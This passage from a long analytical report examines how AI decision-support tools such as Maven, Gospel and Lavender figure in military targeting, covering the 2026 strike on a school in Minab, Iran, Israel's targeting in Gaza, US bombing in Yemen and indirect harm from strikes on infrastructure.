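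The share of flags that are correct also depends on where a force searches. If half of the sites in an area were military, 95 per cent of the same detector's flags would be correct. A system that has done well around known bases may do much worse when searching a whole city.

Errors also build up when one judgement depends on many smaller ones. Stadelmann and colleagues give the example of an industrial inspection model that classifies 95 per cent of image patches correctly. If an item consists of 30 patches and the errors are independent, the model has a 78.5 per cent chance of getting at least one patch wrong.

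### What better sensors and AI checks could repair

Supporters of military AI can reply that it can also find bad data. Software can compare new satellite images with old ones far faster than analysts can, and search public sources for signs that a building has changed. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want automatic checks against services such as Google Maps, with people reviewing any anomaly. US Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

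This reply is strong when the record is old and the building has visibly changed. *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years long online presence* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by TimesLIVE, reports that the school in Minab had a website, a business listing and playground markings visible in satellite images. Automatically comparing these sources with the target record could have raised doubts about the record.

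The workload looks manageable if the checks cover only proposed targets. For example, if 2 per cent of 1,000 targets change use each year, software that is 95 per cent accurate in a monthly check would find one or two real changes a month and raise about 50 false alerts. Only about one alert in 30 would be real, so staff might learn to dismiss them. But rechecking a false alert only takes staff time, which is less serious than the deaths that can result from falsely detecting a target.

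Change detection cannot find a change that leaves no visible trace, such as families replacing soldiers in the same building. It also misses a record that was wrong from the start, because nothing has changed since then. A correct alert is useful only if it reaches the official database and someone is required to deal with it before the strike. Both depend on how the organisation connects its systems.

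Sharper cameras would reduce some misidentifications, such as confusing an oxygen tank with a rocket, but they would not make phone use a better guide to membership of an armed group. New models may repeat the old ones' mistakes if developers train them on the same labels. Holland Michel does not believe anyone can remove bias from these systems altogether. He recommends using each system only where its biases are less likely to matter, which requires knowing what they are.

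An enemy can also exploit public sources. If it knows that an online listing can take a building off a target list, it can list a barracks as a school. A force that knows this may start to distrust genuine listings. The software can flag a conflict between a listing and a target record, but someone still has to find evidence that the enemy could not have planted and that does not come from the old record.

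## The strike on the Minab school

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. US target records still listed the site as a facility of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, although it had been a school for years. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so the public account comes mostly from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg and CNN. These officials agree that the record was out of date but give different reasons why nobody stopped the strike.

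### From naval compound to target

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and a Revolutionary Guard naval base sharing one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a summary of CNN's reporting for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes an image from December 2025, two months before the strike, in which many people were playing in the school yard.

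A US intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Los Angeles Times, 2026, from Bloomberg's reporting). Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but none updated the database. By 2026 targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery. It would date from about 2019, when the walls and play markings already existed, so the imagery's age cannot be the whole explanation. Nobody who used the imagery seems to have asked whether the label still matched it.

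The site had been a low priority. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs the target databases, had historically focused more on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than on Iran's navy, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer.

In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list. Staff entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System under its old classification, and it became a recommended target for the first day, when US forces hit more than 1,000 targets.

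The optional vetting of the target's file was one of two later checks that could have caught the mistake. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be "unthinkable" for a commander to skip vetting for the opening day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether the review included the optional vetting.

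In the other check, reviewers look at the targets again 24 to 48 hours before a planned strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). They would normally send anything odd to computer-vision software that compares old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone requested this for Minab. Albergotti points out that a reviewer with outdated information and no older picture for comparison would have had little reason to doubt the target.

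The Washington Post's sources gave a different version, summarised by Newser, in which the United States had categorised the building as a factory, possibly confusing it with an arms depot nearby. If the two buildings were confused, software that looks for changes at a site might not have found that part of the error. Bloomberg's later account of how the site was classified does not mention a factory.

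The missiles hit on a Saturday, the start of the Iranian school week, when the building was full of young children, KTNV reported. Bloomberg's sources said there were two Tomahawks. PolitiFact reported that Bellingcat, an investigative group that works from public sources, analysed footage of a Tomahawk hitting the area beside the school. The New York Times (2026) noted that only the United States used Tomahawks in the war.

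Iranian state media reported that the strike killed 168 children and 14 teachers. Amnesty International reported 156 dead, including 120 children. *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*, a Bulgarian news report, attributes the same numbers to the local prosecutor, so Amnesty's count may not be independent. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, identified victims by name and reconstructed family trees to reach a minimum of 157 dead and 95 wounded. The three lower counts are probably more accurate, since they are close together and one is based on names, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that a complete list of the dead still did not exist.

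### Ignored warnings or missing ones

Three people told CNN that senior commanders had approved targets in Iran despite database warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). The Bulgarian report adds that the system required a senior officer to approve a site before it went on the strike list. According to 袁, Pentagon leaders kept pressing junior officers for targets in the last days before the war and for weeks after it began.

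Bloomberg's sources gave the software a larger role. They said some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why the staff expected this.

Both accounts could be true if a commander dismissed an alert while an analyst elsewhere took the absence of a warning in Maven as a good sign. But if the databases marked the Minab record as old, Maven staff either could not see the mark or saw it and did nothing, and it is unclear from either account which happened. The warning may also have been too common to be useful. So much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was old that hundreds of records may have carried the same alert, with nothing to distinguish the school's record from the rest.

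If CNN's sources are right, the software gave a correct warning and people overrode it, so this was not automation bias. Extra alerts would do little good because commanders in a hurry could dismiss those too. Making warnings harder to override would be a better remedy. The system could keep an expired record off the strike list until an analyst had looked at a recent image, or a named officer could be required to write down the reason for an exception. Political leaders would also have to accept a shorter target list on the first day.

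Telling a school from a barracks does not require a full target update, which can be slow. From 2017, US intelligence staff needed more than a year to update several thousand outdated targets in North Korea, Bloomberg reported. At that rate, updating 1,000 targets would take months. Looking at one recent picture of each fixed site would have taken far less time.

If Bloomberg's sources are right, the staff made an error of omission. Stricter rules for commanders would not prevent such an error, because commanders would have no warning to override. The staff would need to know exactly what Maven checks, and someone would need the explicit job of checking how old the intelligence is. Software could do part of that job if developers built and tested it for that purpose.

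Neither remedy would have shown commanders the analyst's 2019 remark. For commanders to see such remarks, the Pentagon would have to connect the tool to the target database and require someone to resolve each one. The remark was also more informative than an age warning. An officer who sees that a file is 10 years old may gamble that nothing has changed, but would find it much harder to approve a strike after reading that the building looks like a school.

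### Palantir's reply

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

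Palantir may well be right about the contract, but users who wrongly believe that a program checks for stale data are likely to stop checking for it themselves, whoever caused the misunderstanding. Palantir also had a chance to notice the misunderstanding, because some of its employees, including former senior officers, work inside Central Command's headquarters in Tampa to keep the software running. No public account establishes whether these employees knew what the staff expected of the software.

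After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. It looks for anything that would disqualify the target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but it does not show how many errors the function misses or how many false alarms it raises.

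One way to test the function would be to run it on the Minab file as it stood on 27 February, mixed in with files on sites whose true use investigators have since confirmed. The result would depend on what the function can search. If it can search only what is already in Maven, it could miss a remark in an unconnected tool, just as the staff did. The function could also encourage the habit that Bloomberg's sources described, of expecting Maven to catch stale intelligence. Staff had no good reason to expect this before, but now that they do, they may look less carefully for whatever the function misses.

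### The civilian-protection staff

The Pentagon adopted its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme in 2022, after a mistaken drone strike in Kabul the year before. ProPublica traces the strategy to work that began during Trump's first presidency. About 200 people worked on the programme, about 30 of them at a coordinating centre called the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Their checks on a proposed target included mapping the civilian surroundings, assessing whether civilians were likely to be present and developing less risky ways to strike.

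Hegseth dismantled most of this. Bloomberg's sources said he cut staff across several teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, although Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reports that the command later refilled a few posts to help with the Iran campaign.

Nobody from the programme reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The officials who described the investigation to Bloomberg blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning and operations. Such reviews were never mandatory, though they had become routine.

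The workload alone would have been too much for one person. At 15 minutes per target, which is a conservative guess, reviewing 1,000 targets would take 250 hours. That is more than six weeks of full-time work for one person, or about three working days for a team of ten.

The evidence is too weak to say with certainty that the cuts and Hegseth's emphasis on lethality over legality led to the strike, although a former Pentagon official quoted by KTNV called it their natural result. Bloomberg's sources did not know whether a civilian-harm review would have raised doubts about the site. A review probably had a good chance of doing so, because anyone mapping the neighbourhood would have been looking for schools, and this one was easy to find online. But the wrong record went uncorrected from 2019 until 2026, including during the programme's best-staffed years. The DIA was responsible for maintaining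 the database, so the programme could have helped only if someone had asked its staff to examine this target.

Human Rights Watch (2026) credits US forces with improving their targeting in recent years, partly by using teams that advised on the civilian environment. According to Military Times, a review released by the Pentagon's inspector general in May 2026 found that this system had decayed: staff had been lost or reassigned, funding had ended for a platform to manage data on civilian harm, and a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Federal law still requires the Pentagon to run the Center of Excellence. The loss of the data platform makes it even harder to compare strikes prepared with and without AI.

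Central Command says it is paying more attention to the problem, and in October it held a symposium on civilian harm with technical experts and foreign allies. These efforts may lead to better procedures, but someone still has to review the targets.

### The UN's finding and the Pentagon's silence

In September 2026 the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. It said the failure "went beyond negligence" and found reasonable grounds to conclude that this strike and another US attack the same day were war crimes. The Iranian newspaper Tehran Times reported in *Massie forces House vote to impeach Hegseth over Iran war* that the mission called the strike indiscriminate and found no evidence of military activity at the school that day. The Jerusalem Post reported that the mission had asked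 to visit the site but did not get permission.

"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. Whether the failure went beyond negligence depends largely on what the people who approved the target knew. If commanders knowingly set aside warnings about the record, as CNN's sources say, the UN's description is easier to defend. If they saw no warning and wrongly assumed that software had checked the file, "negligence" seems the better word.

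Admiral Cooper of Central Command told Congress in May that the investigation was "complex" because the school sat on an active cruise missile site, according to The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief*. Such a site could explain why US forces attacked the area, but it would not make the school a lawful target. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg described the strike as an error.

Bloomberg's sources said some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Within a week, analysts had completed the first two stages of a standard damage assessment, which also indicated US responsibility. In the third stage, the DIA would normally review all the relevant imagery and intelligence, but Cohen reports that nobody had ordered this by early July. CNN's sources called the omission unprecedented for such a prominent strike. A US official replied that an independent investigation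 was meant to replace the third stage and should not involve agencies that had played a part in the strike.

The official's argument has some merit, since the DIA had supplied the outdated data. But the inquiry was not wholly independent of Central Command. Cooper ordered it, and although he chose an Air Force general from outside his command to lead it, the report went back to Central Command for review. CNN's sources said only a handful of officers could see what the interviews had revealed, while other commanders who could have learned from it were still launching strikes.

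On 10 March a White House spokesperson said the Pentagon would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA. The general submitted his report in April. On 19 May Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", as Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported. In July Trump said that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was possible, but he doubted there could be a conclusive report.

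In October, advisers to Hegseth told Pentagon staff they intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Members of Congress were by then working on bills to force its release. On 22 November, after the elections, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), drawing on an article in The Atlantic, reported that the causes of the strike remained undisclosed. There was still no sign of the report in early December.

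### How the four views read the case

Albergotti argues that human analysts missed changes in satellite images or failed to put what they knew into the database, and that software able to compare images or search the internet could have prevented the strike. According to the Oman Observer's reprint, the first investigators also thought new technology was an unlikely cause. Their view is compatible with later reports of overreliance on AI, because the false label came from people and predated the rush to war, while reliance on Maven may help explain why nobody corrected it. The strike is a good argument for building software that checks old records, but it is not evidence that the version of Maven in use that day made strikes more accurate.

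People who think approval is not control emphasize that many people handled the file. Defense One (2026) argues that the strike indicates Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate it. Bloomberg's account fits this reading. CNN's fits it less well, because commanders who have a warning and the authority to wait have some control, even if they choose not to use it.

The view that institutions cause accidents explains the most about the strike, including the unconnected tools, the neglected fixed sites, the deadline and the staff cuts. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told Bloomberg that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said the targeting profession had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. But the same institution, working more slowly without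 Maven, might have noticed the school.

A ban on autonomous weapons would not have prevented the strike, because people chose the target. Amnesty's broader demand, that companies and states stop supplying AI for the kill chain, would have denied Central Command the use of Maven. It might then have hit fewer places on the first day. But the Guard's navy was high on its target list, so the Minab site, still mislabeled, might have stayed on even a shorter list.

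Four sets of records could settle much of this disagreement:

| Record | What it could establish | How it would bear on the views |
|---|---|---|
| The investigation report and the orders behind it | Whether commanders overrode warnings, and who set the deadline | Knowing overrides under pressure from above would support the institutional view |
| Maven's log for the Minab file | Which label, dates and warnings each reviewer saw, and for how long | No visible warning, or only seconds to look, would support the view that approval is not control |
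| Palantir's contract and training material | What staff had learned about Maven's checks | A false assurance would point to Palantir or the trainers, and a clear caution to the staff or their supervisors |
| Results of the new function on all the first-day targets | How many other records were wrong, and whether it catches Minab | A high catch rate with few false alarms would support using AI to check targets |

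In July, 25 Democratic members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked Hegseth and Cooper for the complete investigation, an unclassified version, a plan to prevent another such strike and a briefing. They did not ask separately for Maven's logs. The logs could matter as much as the interviews, because people under pressure can misremember what was on their screens, as the crew of the Vincennes did.

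## Does faster targeting kill more civilians?

The strike on the Minab school followed a rush to finish a target list, but one strike cannot show whether faster targeting generally kills more civilians. Israel's war in Gaza and the US bombing of Yemen in 2025 provide broader evidence, though neither is conclusive.

### What speed changes

Suppose a force strikes 100 targets a week and 2 per cent of them are wrong, which makes two wrong strikes. Speed could raise that number in three ways (all the figures are invented):

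- Reviewers have less time for each target and miss more errors. The error rate rises to 3 per cent, and the force makes three wrong strikes.
- The force strikes 1,000 targets a week. Even if reviewers are as careful as before, it makes 20 wrong strikes.
- Commanders want more targets than the good evidence supports, so they accept weaker evidence. The error rate rises to 5 per cent, and the force makes five wrong strikes.

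Extra reviewers would help with hurried checks but not with weak evidence, because even a reviewer with plenty of time will approve a target that meets a low standard. The number of strikes is the hardest problem to offset. A force that strikes ten times as many targets has to cut its error rate by 90% to keep the number of wrong strikes the same. More strikes also mean more deaths among civilians near correctly identified targets, and the error rate does not include those deaths.

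Speed can also spare civilians. As the Pentagon argues, staff who no longer have to collect data can use that time to check targets. Faster strikes also rely on more recent information. A house that was empty on Monday may have a family in it by Thursday, so a force that can strike within an hour of looking is less likely to kill civilians than one that needs three days.

Blaise Misztal, of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, told the Washington Post that finding the enemy's weapons faster makes a war shorter and less deadly. The Post quoted him in a December 2024 investigation of Israel's targeting software, which the NZ Herald republished. His argument is strongest when the enemy has a limited number of targets and the war ends once they are gone. The Post found that when Israel's list of prepared targets in Gaza ran low, software refilled it, which let the bombing continue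 at the same pace. The war had already lasted 14 months when the investigation was published, though it might have lasted even longer without the software.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Before the war, Israeli analysts had to confirm each target with at least two independent sources. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to approve it. The Gospel system automates much of the search for targets by running hundreds of algorithms over intercepted messages, satellite images and social networks. It proposes the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other military sites for an analyst to vet.

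Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year, while the Gospel software produced 100 a day. On 2 November 2023, less than four weeks into the war, the military announced that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. At 100 a day, Gospel would have found only about 2,700 in that time. Either it had become much faster or most of the 12,000 came from older lists, so the announcement is not a reliable measure of what the software added.

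Lavender suggests people to target, rather than places. It estimates how likely someone is to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad, using signs such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Fortune (2024), summarising an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, reports that the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and that its list at one point held as many as 37,000 people. Intelligence officers told +972 that the system was right about 90 per cent of the time.

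If one name in ten was wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. This figure doesn't measure civilian deaths, because people on the list were not necessarily attacked, and strikes on real militants at home could also kill their relatives. The error rate depends on who counts as a militant. Longreads (2024) quotes +972 as reporting that Lavender sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to an armed group.

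Commanders also influence the error rate when they choose the minimum score for treating someone as a target. If they lower it from 90 to 70, they add people against whom the evidence is weaker, so the additions will probably include a higher share of mistakes than the existing list.

One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and felt he contributed nothing except "a stamp of approval", according to a Guardian report reposted by Ednews. According to Fortune, officers mostly just confirmed that the target was a man. Lack of time does not fully explain such short checks. Even 100 targets at 20 seconds each would take only about 33 minutes, so unless other duties filled his day, he could have spent several minutes on each. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* offers another explanation, that the army did not require officers to check thoroughly.

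The Israeli military (IDF) rejected this account. It told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack, and that the military used no AI to predict whether someone was a terrorist. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently. The accounts may differ partly because the officers described what some units did, while the IDF described what its rules required. But they conflict directly on prediction, and three people familiar with the systems later told the Post that Lavender did score people by their likelihood of being militants.

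The Post's sources said vetting took from three minutes to five hours, but they considered the standard of evidence more important. At the start of the war, the military cut the human intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. Some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without any confirmation.

Kahn and colleagues, citing the Post's investigation, say that early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. The Post's evidence supports the point about commanders but does not rule out checks lasting seconds, because one of its sources said that at times the only confirmation required was that the target was male. Practice probably varied between units and from week to week.

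Estimates of civilian harm became cruder too. For a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, one unit counted the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower to estimate how many people remained in a district, then divided that estimate by the district's usual population. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the software showed a green light and the building could go to a commander for a decision. The method missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had died. A district average also cannot show whether a particular building is empty. A soldier in the unit said phoning residents would have been more accurate but much slower.

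Many of the deaths in Gaza may have come from strikes on correctly identified targets. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, said that in 2014 the military accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights group, says that in this war it accepted about 15 for a low-level militant. The IDF says it assesses each strike individually and that its legal policy did not change.

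+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* blames looser rules and AI together, which seems the most plausible explanation. A higher limit on civilian deaths does more harm when software can find thousands of junior fighters to target. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, concludes that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Mimran, who thinks Western armed forces must adopt such tools, said they had transformed the pace of targeting but not its quality.

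### How long a proper check takes

Staff hours are a better measure of review time than the 86 seconds per decision that War on the Rocks calculated for Iran. Checking 1,000 targets for 20 minutes each takes about 333 staff hours. The table compares this with the shortest and longest checks that sources described for Gaza.

| Time per target | Staff hours for 1,000 targets | People needed to finish in one eight-hour shift |
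|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 6 | 1 |
| 3 minutes | 50 | 7 |
| 20 minutes | 333 | 42 |
| 5 hours | 5,000 | 625 |

Planners prepare first-day targets in advance, so staff can do most of this work before a war starts. Spread over 30 days, 333 hours is about 11 hours a day, less than two people working full time. The pace of the first day in Iran therefore did not in itself force anyone to hurry, though a late change to the target list, or a late demand for a longer one, could.

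The pressure is greater once the prepared targets run out. Airwars director Emily Tripp said that US forces hit 13,000 targets in Iran in 40 days, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Pentagon says it killed at least 150 Yemeni civilians last year*. That is an average of 325 targets a day, which at 20 minutes each would take 108 staff hours a day, or 14 people working eight-hour shifts. Fourteen people is a small number for a force of that size, but Central Command had cut its civilian-protection team to one person.

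Twenty minutes will not always be enough for a check, for instance if the reviewer has to wait for a new satellite image. A mobile missile launcher may also leave before the check is over, so time pressure is a much better excuse for a mistake about a vehicle than for one about a building.

### Two campaigns in Yemen

From January 2024 to January 2025, US and British forces bombed the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group that was attacking ships in the Red Sea. On 15 March 2025 the Trump administration began a more intense campaign, Operation Rough Rider, which ended in early May.

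Airwars found that Rough Rider killed at least 224 civilians, according to Middle East Eye's *'Unprecedented' civilian death toll in Yemen from US air strikes in 2025* (2025). Airwars' *US Forces in Yemen* estimates that all US military action in the country killed 25 to 42 civilians during Joe Biden's presidency. So Rough Rider killed at least five times as many civilians in 52 days as US forces had in those four years.

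Airwars does not give a total number of strikes for either campaign. The Guardian's *Trump’s Yemen bombings killed nearly as many civilians as 23 previous years* (2025) mentions 33 strikes, but these are probably only the incidents in which Airwars recorded civilian harm, since the same article gives a US figure of 1,000.

Other counts of the strikes in Rough Rider differ by a factor of three, probably because a raid on several buildings can count as one strike or as many. The Yemen Data Project counted 339. Yeni Yemen's *International Report* cites 461, from the conflict monitor ACLED, and Shinn's *An Assessment of US Airstrikes on Houthi Rebels in Yemen* (2025) cites more than 1,100, from the journal CTC Sentinel. The Pentagon counted targets instead of strikes and said it had hit more than 1,000 by 29 April, according to The Intercept (2025). The Pentagon's figure for civilian deaths in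 2024, reported in Aaj News' *US strikes in Yemen killed 153 civilians, wounded 243 in 2025* (2026), covers all US operations.

| Who counted | Civilians killed, earlier campaign | Civilians killed, Rough Rider | Strikes in Rough Rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airwars | 25–42 (all of Biden's term) | At least 224 | No total |
| Yemen Data Project | 21 | At least 238 | 339 |
| ACLED | No separate civilian figure | 131 | 461 |
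| Pentagon | 2 (all US operations in 2024) | 153, with 15 assessments pending | More than 1,000 targets |

The larger number of strikes explains only part of the increase in civilian deaths. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, said that Trump launched two to three times as many strikes as Biden, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Yemen Data Project's figures show civilian deaths rising elevenfold. If both are right, civilian deaths per strike rose four- to sixfold. The Inquirer also puts the earlier campaign at 930 strikes, which would make the rise per strike even steeper. But that figure may not be an independent count, because it nearly matches the 931 raids that the Houthi leader claimed for 2024, as reported in Yemen Monitor's *Houthi Leader Claims 106 Killed, 314 Injured in US Airstrikes in 2024*.

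Two attacks, on Ras Isa port and on a detention centre for migrants in Saada, account for 152 of the 224 deaths that Airwars recorded. The other 72 deaths are roughly two to three times the estimate for Biden's term, about what the extra strikes alone might produce. Much of the increase therefore depends more on why US forces bombed those two places than on the quality of hundreds of quick checks.

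The aims of the bombing had also changed. According to UCDP's *United Kingdom, United States of America*, an entry in a Swedish conflict database, the earlier strikes focused on missiles and drones in a coastal province, while Rough Rider aimed to eliminate the Houthi leadership. Leaders tend to live in cities, and Yemen Monitor's *Shocking Report* quotes Airwars' finding that civilian harm in 2025 was concentrated in densely populated areas such as Sanaa, unlike the harm under Biden.

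On or about the first day of the US campaign against the Houthis, US forces destroyed an apartment building to kill a Houthi missile commander. Mike Waltz, then the national security adviser, wrote that they had positively identified the man walking into his girlfriend's building. If so, a slower check of his identity would not have protected the building's other occupants.

The pace of strikes may still have mattered. Strikes were at least seven times as frequent in Rough Rider as in the year before, according to the Yemen Data Project's figures. Wes Bryant, who used to lead the Pentagon's assessments of civilian harm, told Airwars that the usual work to protect civilians was nearly impossible at that intensity. But he also blamed the dense cities, the lack of allied troops on the ground and poor intelligence, so he did not isolate the effect of speed.

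The comparison is even weaker evidence about the effect of AI. The president, the defence secretary, the aims and the types of target all changed between the campaigns, and Britain went from main partner to a minor role. Central Command was already using Maven in 2024, so the comparison does not separate bombing with AI from bombing without it. The number of targets that came from software is not public for either campaign.

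US forces hit about 15 times as many targets a day in Iran as in Yemen. Responsible Statecraft cites an estimate by the monitoring group HRANA of at least 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran, or about one for every eight targets, compared with about one for every five in Yemen. Both rates are rough, because the Iran deaths may include victims of Israeli strikes and wartime counts usually miss people. They provide no evidence that a faster campaign kills more civilians per target, but the estimated total in Iran was more than seven times as high as in Yemen, as one would expect from so many more strikes.

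### The records an answer would need

To find out whether speed or AI makes strikes more dangerous, armed forces would have to keep the following for every proposed target, including those they reject:

- Whether an analyst or software proposed it, with the software version, the score and the cut-off then in force.
- The evidence behind it, how old that evidence was, and any rule that a commander relaxed.
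- Who reviewed it, what they saw, how long they took and what they decided.
- How many civilian deaths the planners expected, and how many the commander was willing to accept.
- What the target turned out to be and how many civilians died, according to investigators from outside the unit that attacked.

Current records fall well short of this. Intelligence reports to senior Israeli commanders did not show whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm. "Everything was treated as the same," a former official told the Post. In August 2026, the Pentagon still had 15 assessments of the 2025 Yemen strikes pending. In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) criticises Britain's defence ministry for failing to record civilian harm while it plans more automated targeting.

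Even complete records could mislead, because staff tend to give the easiest targets the quickest checks, which would make quick checks look safe. A force could avoid this by choosing some approved targets at random for a second, much fuller check before the attack. The share overturned would indicate how many errors ordinary review misses, and the second check would stop some wrong strikes. Reliably telling a 3 per cent error rate among targets approved by fast review from a 2 per cent rate under slow review would take about 3,800 targets of each kind. The total of 7,600 is fewer than US forces hit in Iran in 40 days.

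## Accidental damage to ports, power, water and other infrastructure

Reviewers usually check what a target is and who is near it, but for a power station or a port they also need to know what depends on it. A strike on a substation can leave a hospital several kilometres away without water, even if software labelled the substation correctly, the file was current and nobody was within range of the blast. Better image recognition would not prevent this, because an image does not show those dependencies.

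Official casualty counts mostly leave out the indirect harm caused by damage to infrastructure. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) covers people whom US operations killed or injured directly. It would not include someone who died a month after a strike because the damage left a clinic without clean water.

### From a substation to a hospital

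Suppose an air strike destroys a substation, which converts high-voltage electricity for use in a district. The harm could reach a hospital in three steps, and a targeting system would need different data for each:

1. The water pumps lose power. The system would need to know which pumping stations the substation feeds, whether another line could supply them, and how long their backup generators could run on the fuel they have.
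2. The taps run dry. The system would need to know how much water the district's tanks hold, how fast people use it, and which hospitals are on that network.
3. The hospital runs short. The system would need to know the size of the hospital's own tank, whether it has a well or could get water by truck, and how many patients need treatments such as dialysis, which uses a lot of water.

The harm depends on how long repairs take as well as on how the systems are connected. In a hypothetical case where the district's tanks hold 12 hours of water and the hospital's tank holds another 24, the hospital runs out 36 hours after the pumps stop. It keeps its supply if engineers restore power within a day, but has no water for a day and a half if they need three days. So the system would also need data on whether the utility has a spare transformer and whether repair crews could reach the site during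 the fighting. Utilities and hospitals hold most of this information, and some of it changes daily.

Reviewing targets one at a time can miss the most harmful combinations. A city's water pumps may keep running on diesel generators if it loses a substation, or on mains power if it loses a fuel terminal. Destroying both may stop the pumps, even though each target looked acceptable to the person who reviewed it.

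Yemen shows how closely fuel, power, water and healthcare are linked. On 27 April 2025, a power station in Aden, in the government-held south, ran out of fuel and shut down. Blackouts then affected about 70 per cent of the city, according to the Sana'a Center's *Food Security Deteriorates Amid Aid Cuts, Sanctions, Conflict, Inflation* (2025). ACAPS, which analyses humanitarian crises, warned in its *Yemen Joint Monitoring Report* (2026) that power cuts and possible fuel shortages were putting more strain on water systems and healthcare.

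### Why "fuel terminal" does not settle the law

The law of war has no separate category for dual-use infrastructure. As with any other object, a power station that serves both civilians and troops may be attacked only if it contributes to military action and attacking it would bring a military advantage. The attacker must also meet the duties of proportionality and precaution. The label "fuel terminal" is not enough to apply these rules, because it doesn't show whose fuel is in the tanks, whether troops depend on it, whether they have other supplies or what civilians would lose.

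These questions all arose on 17 April 2025, when US forces deliberately bombed Ras Isa, an oil port on Yemen's Red Sea coast. Central Command announced that it had acted to "eliminate this source of fuel" for the Houthis and to weaken them economically. The case therefore shows what can happen when a force hits the installation it meant to hit.

The Department of War found that the attack killed 80 civilians and injured 171. It did not visit the site, which was in contested territory, and decided that payments to victims were not appropriate. Airwars (2025) identified 84 dead by name, most of them port employees. At least three were children and two were emergency or civil defence workers. Most of the port workers killed were their families' main earners, and those families have since fallen deeper into poverty and hunger, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. airstrikes targeting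 Houthis killed scores of civilians in Yemen* (2026).

Human Rights Watch (2025) accepts that ports and oil tanks can be lawful targets when an armed group uses them. But it argues that earning revenue for the enemy does not make a port a lawful target, because almost any profitable business would then qualify. It knew of no public evidence that weapons passed through Ras Isa or that the Houthi military took the oil. The United States has long read the law more broadly than most countries, treating some property that sustains an enemy's war effort as a military objective. The Sana'a Center cites an estimate that the Houthis collected $789 million in taxes and customs at the Red Sea ports between May 2023 and June 2024, which supports the claim that the ports helped pay for the war. Better data on the port would not resolve the legal dispute over whether helping to pay for a war makes a port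 a lawful target.

Better data could help in estimating an attack's military advantage. The analyst Mohammad Al Basha told The National (2025) that since July 2024 the Houthis had spread their fuel among petrol stations, tanks and road tankers, so civilians would feel the loss first. If he was right, the attack did less military damage than the terminal's size suggested.

### What happened to Yemen's supplies

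About 70 per cent of Yemen's commercial imports and 80 per cent of its humanitarian aid pass through Ras Isa and two nearby ports, according to Human Rights Watch. Its sources said the attack had destroyed or badly damaged several berths, the customs area and the unloading facilities.

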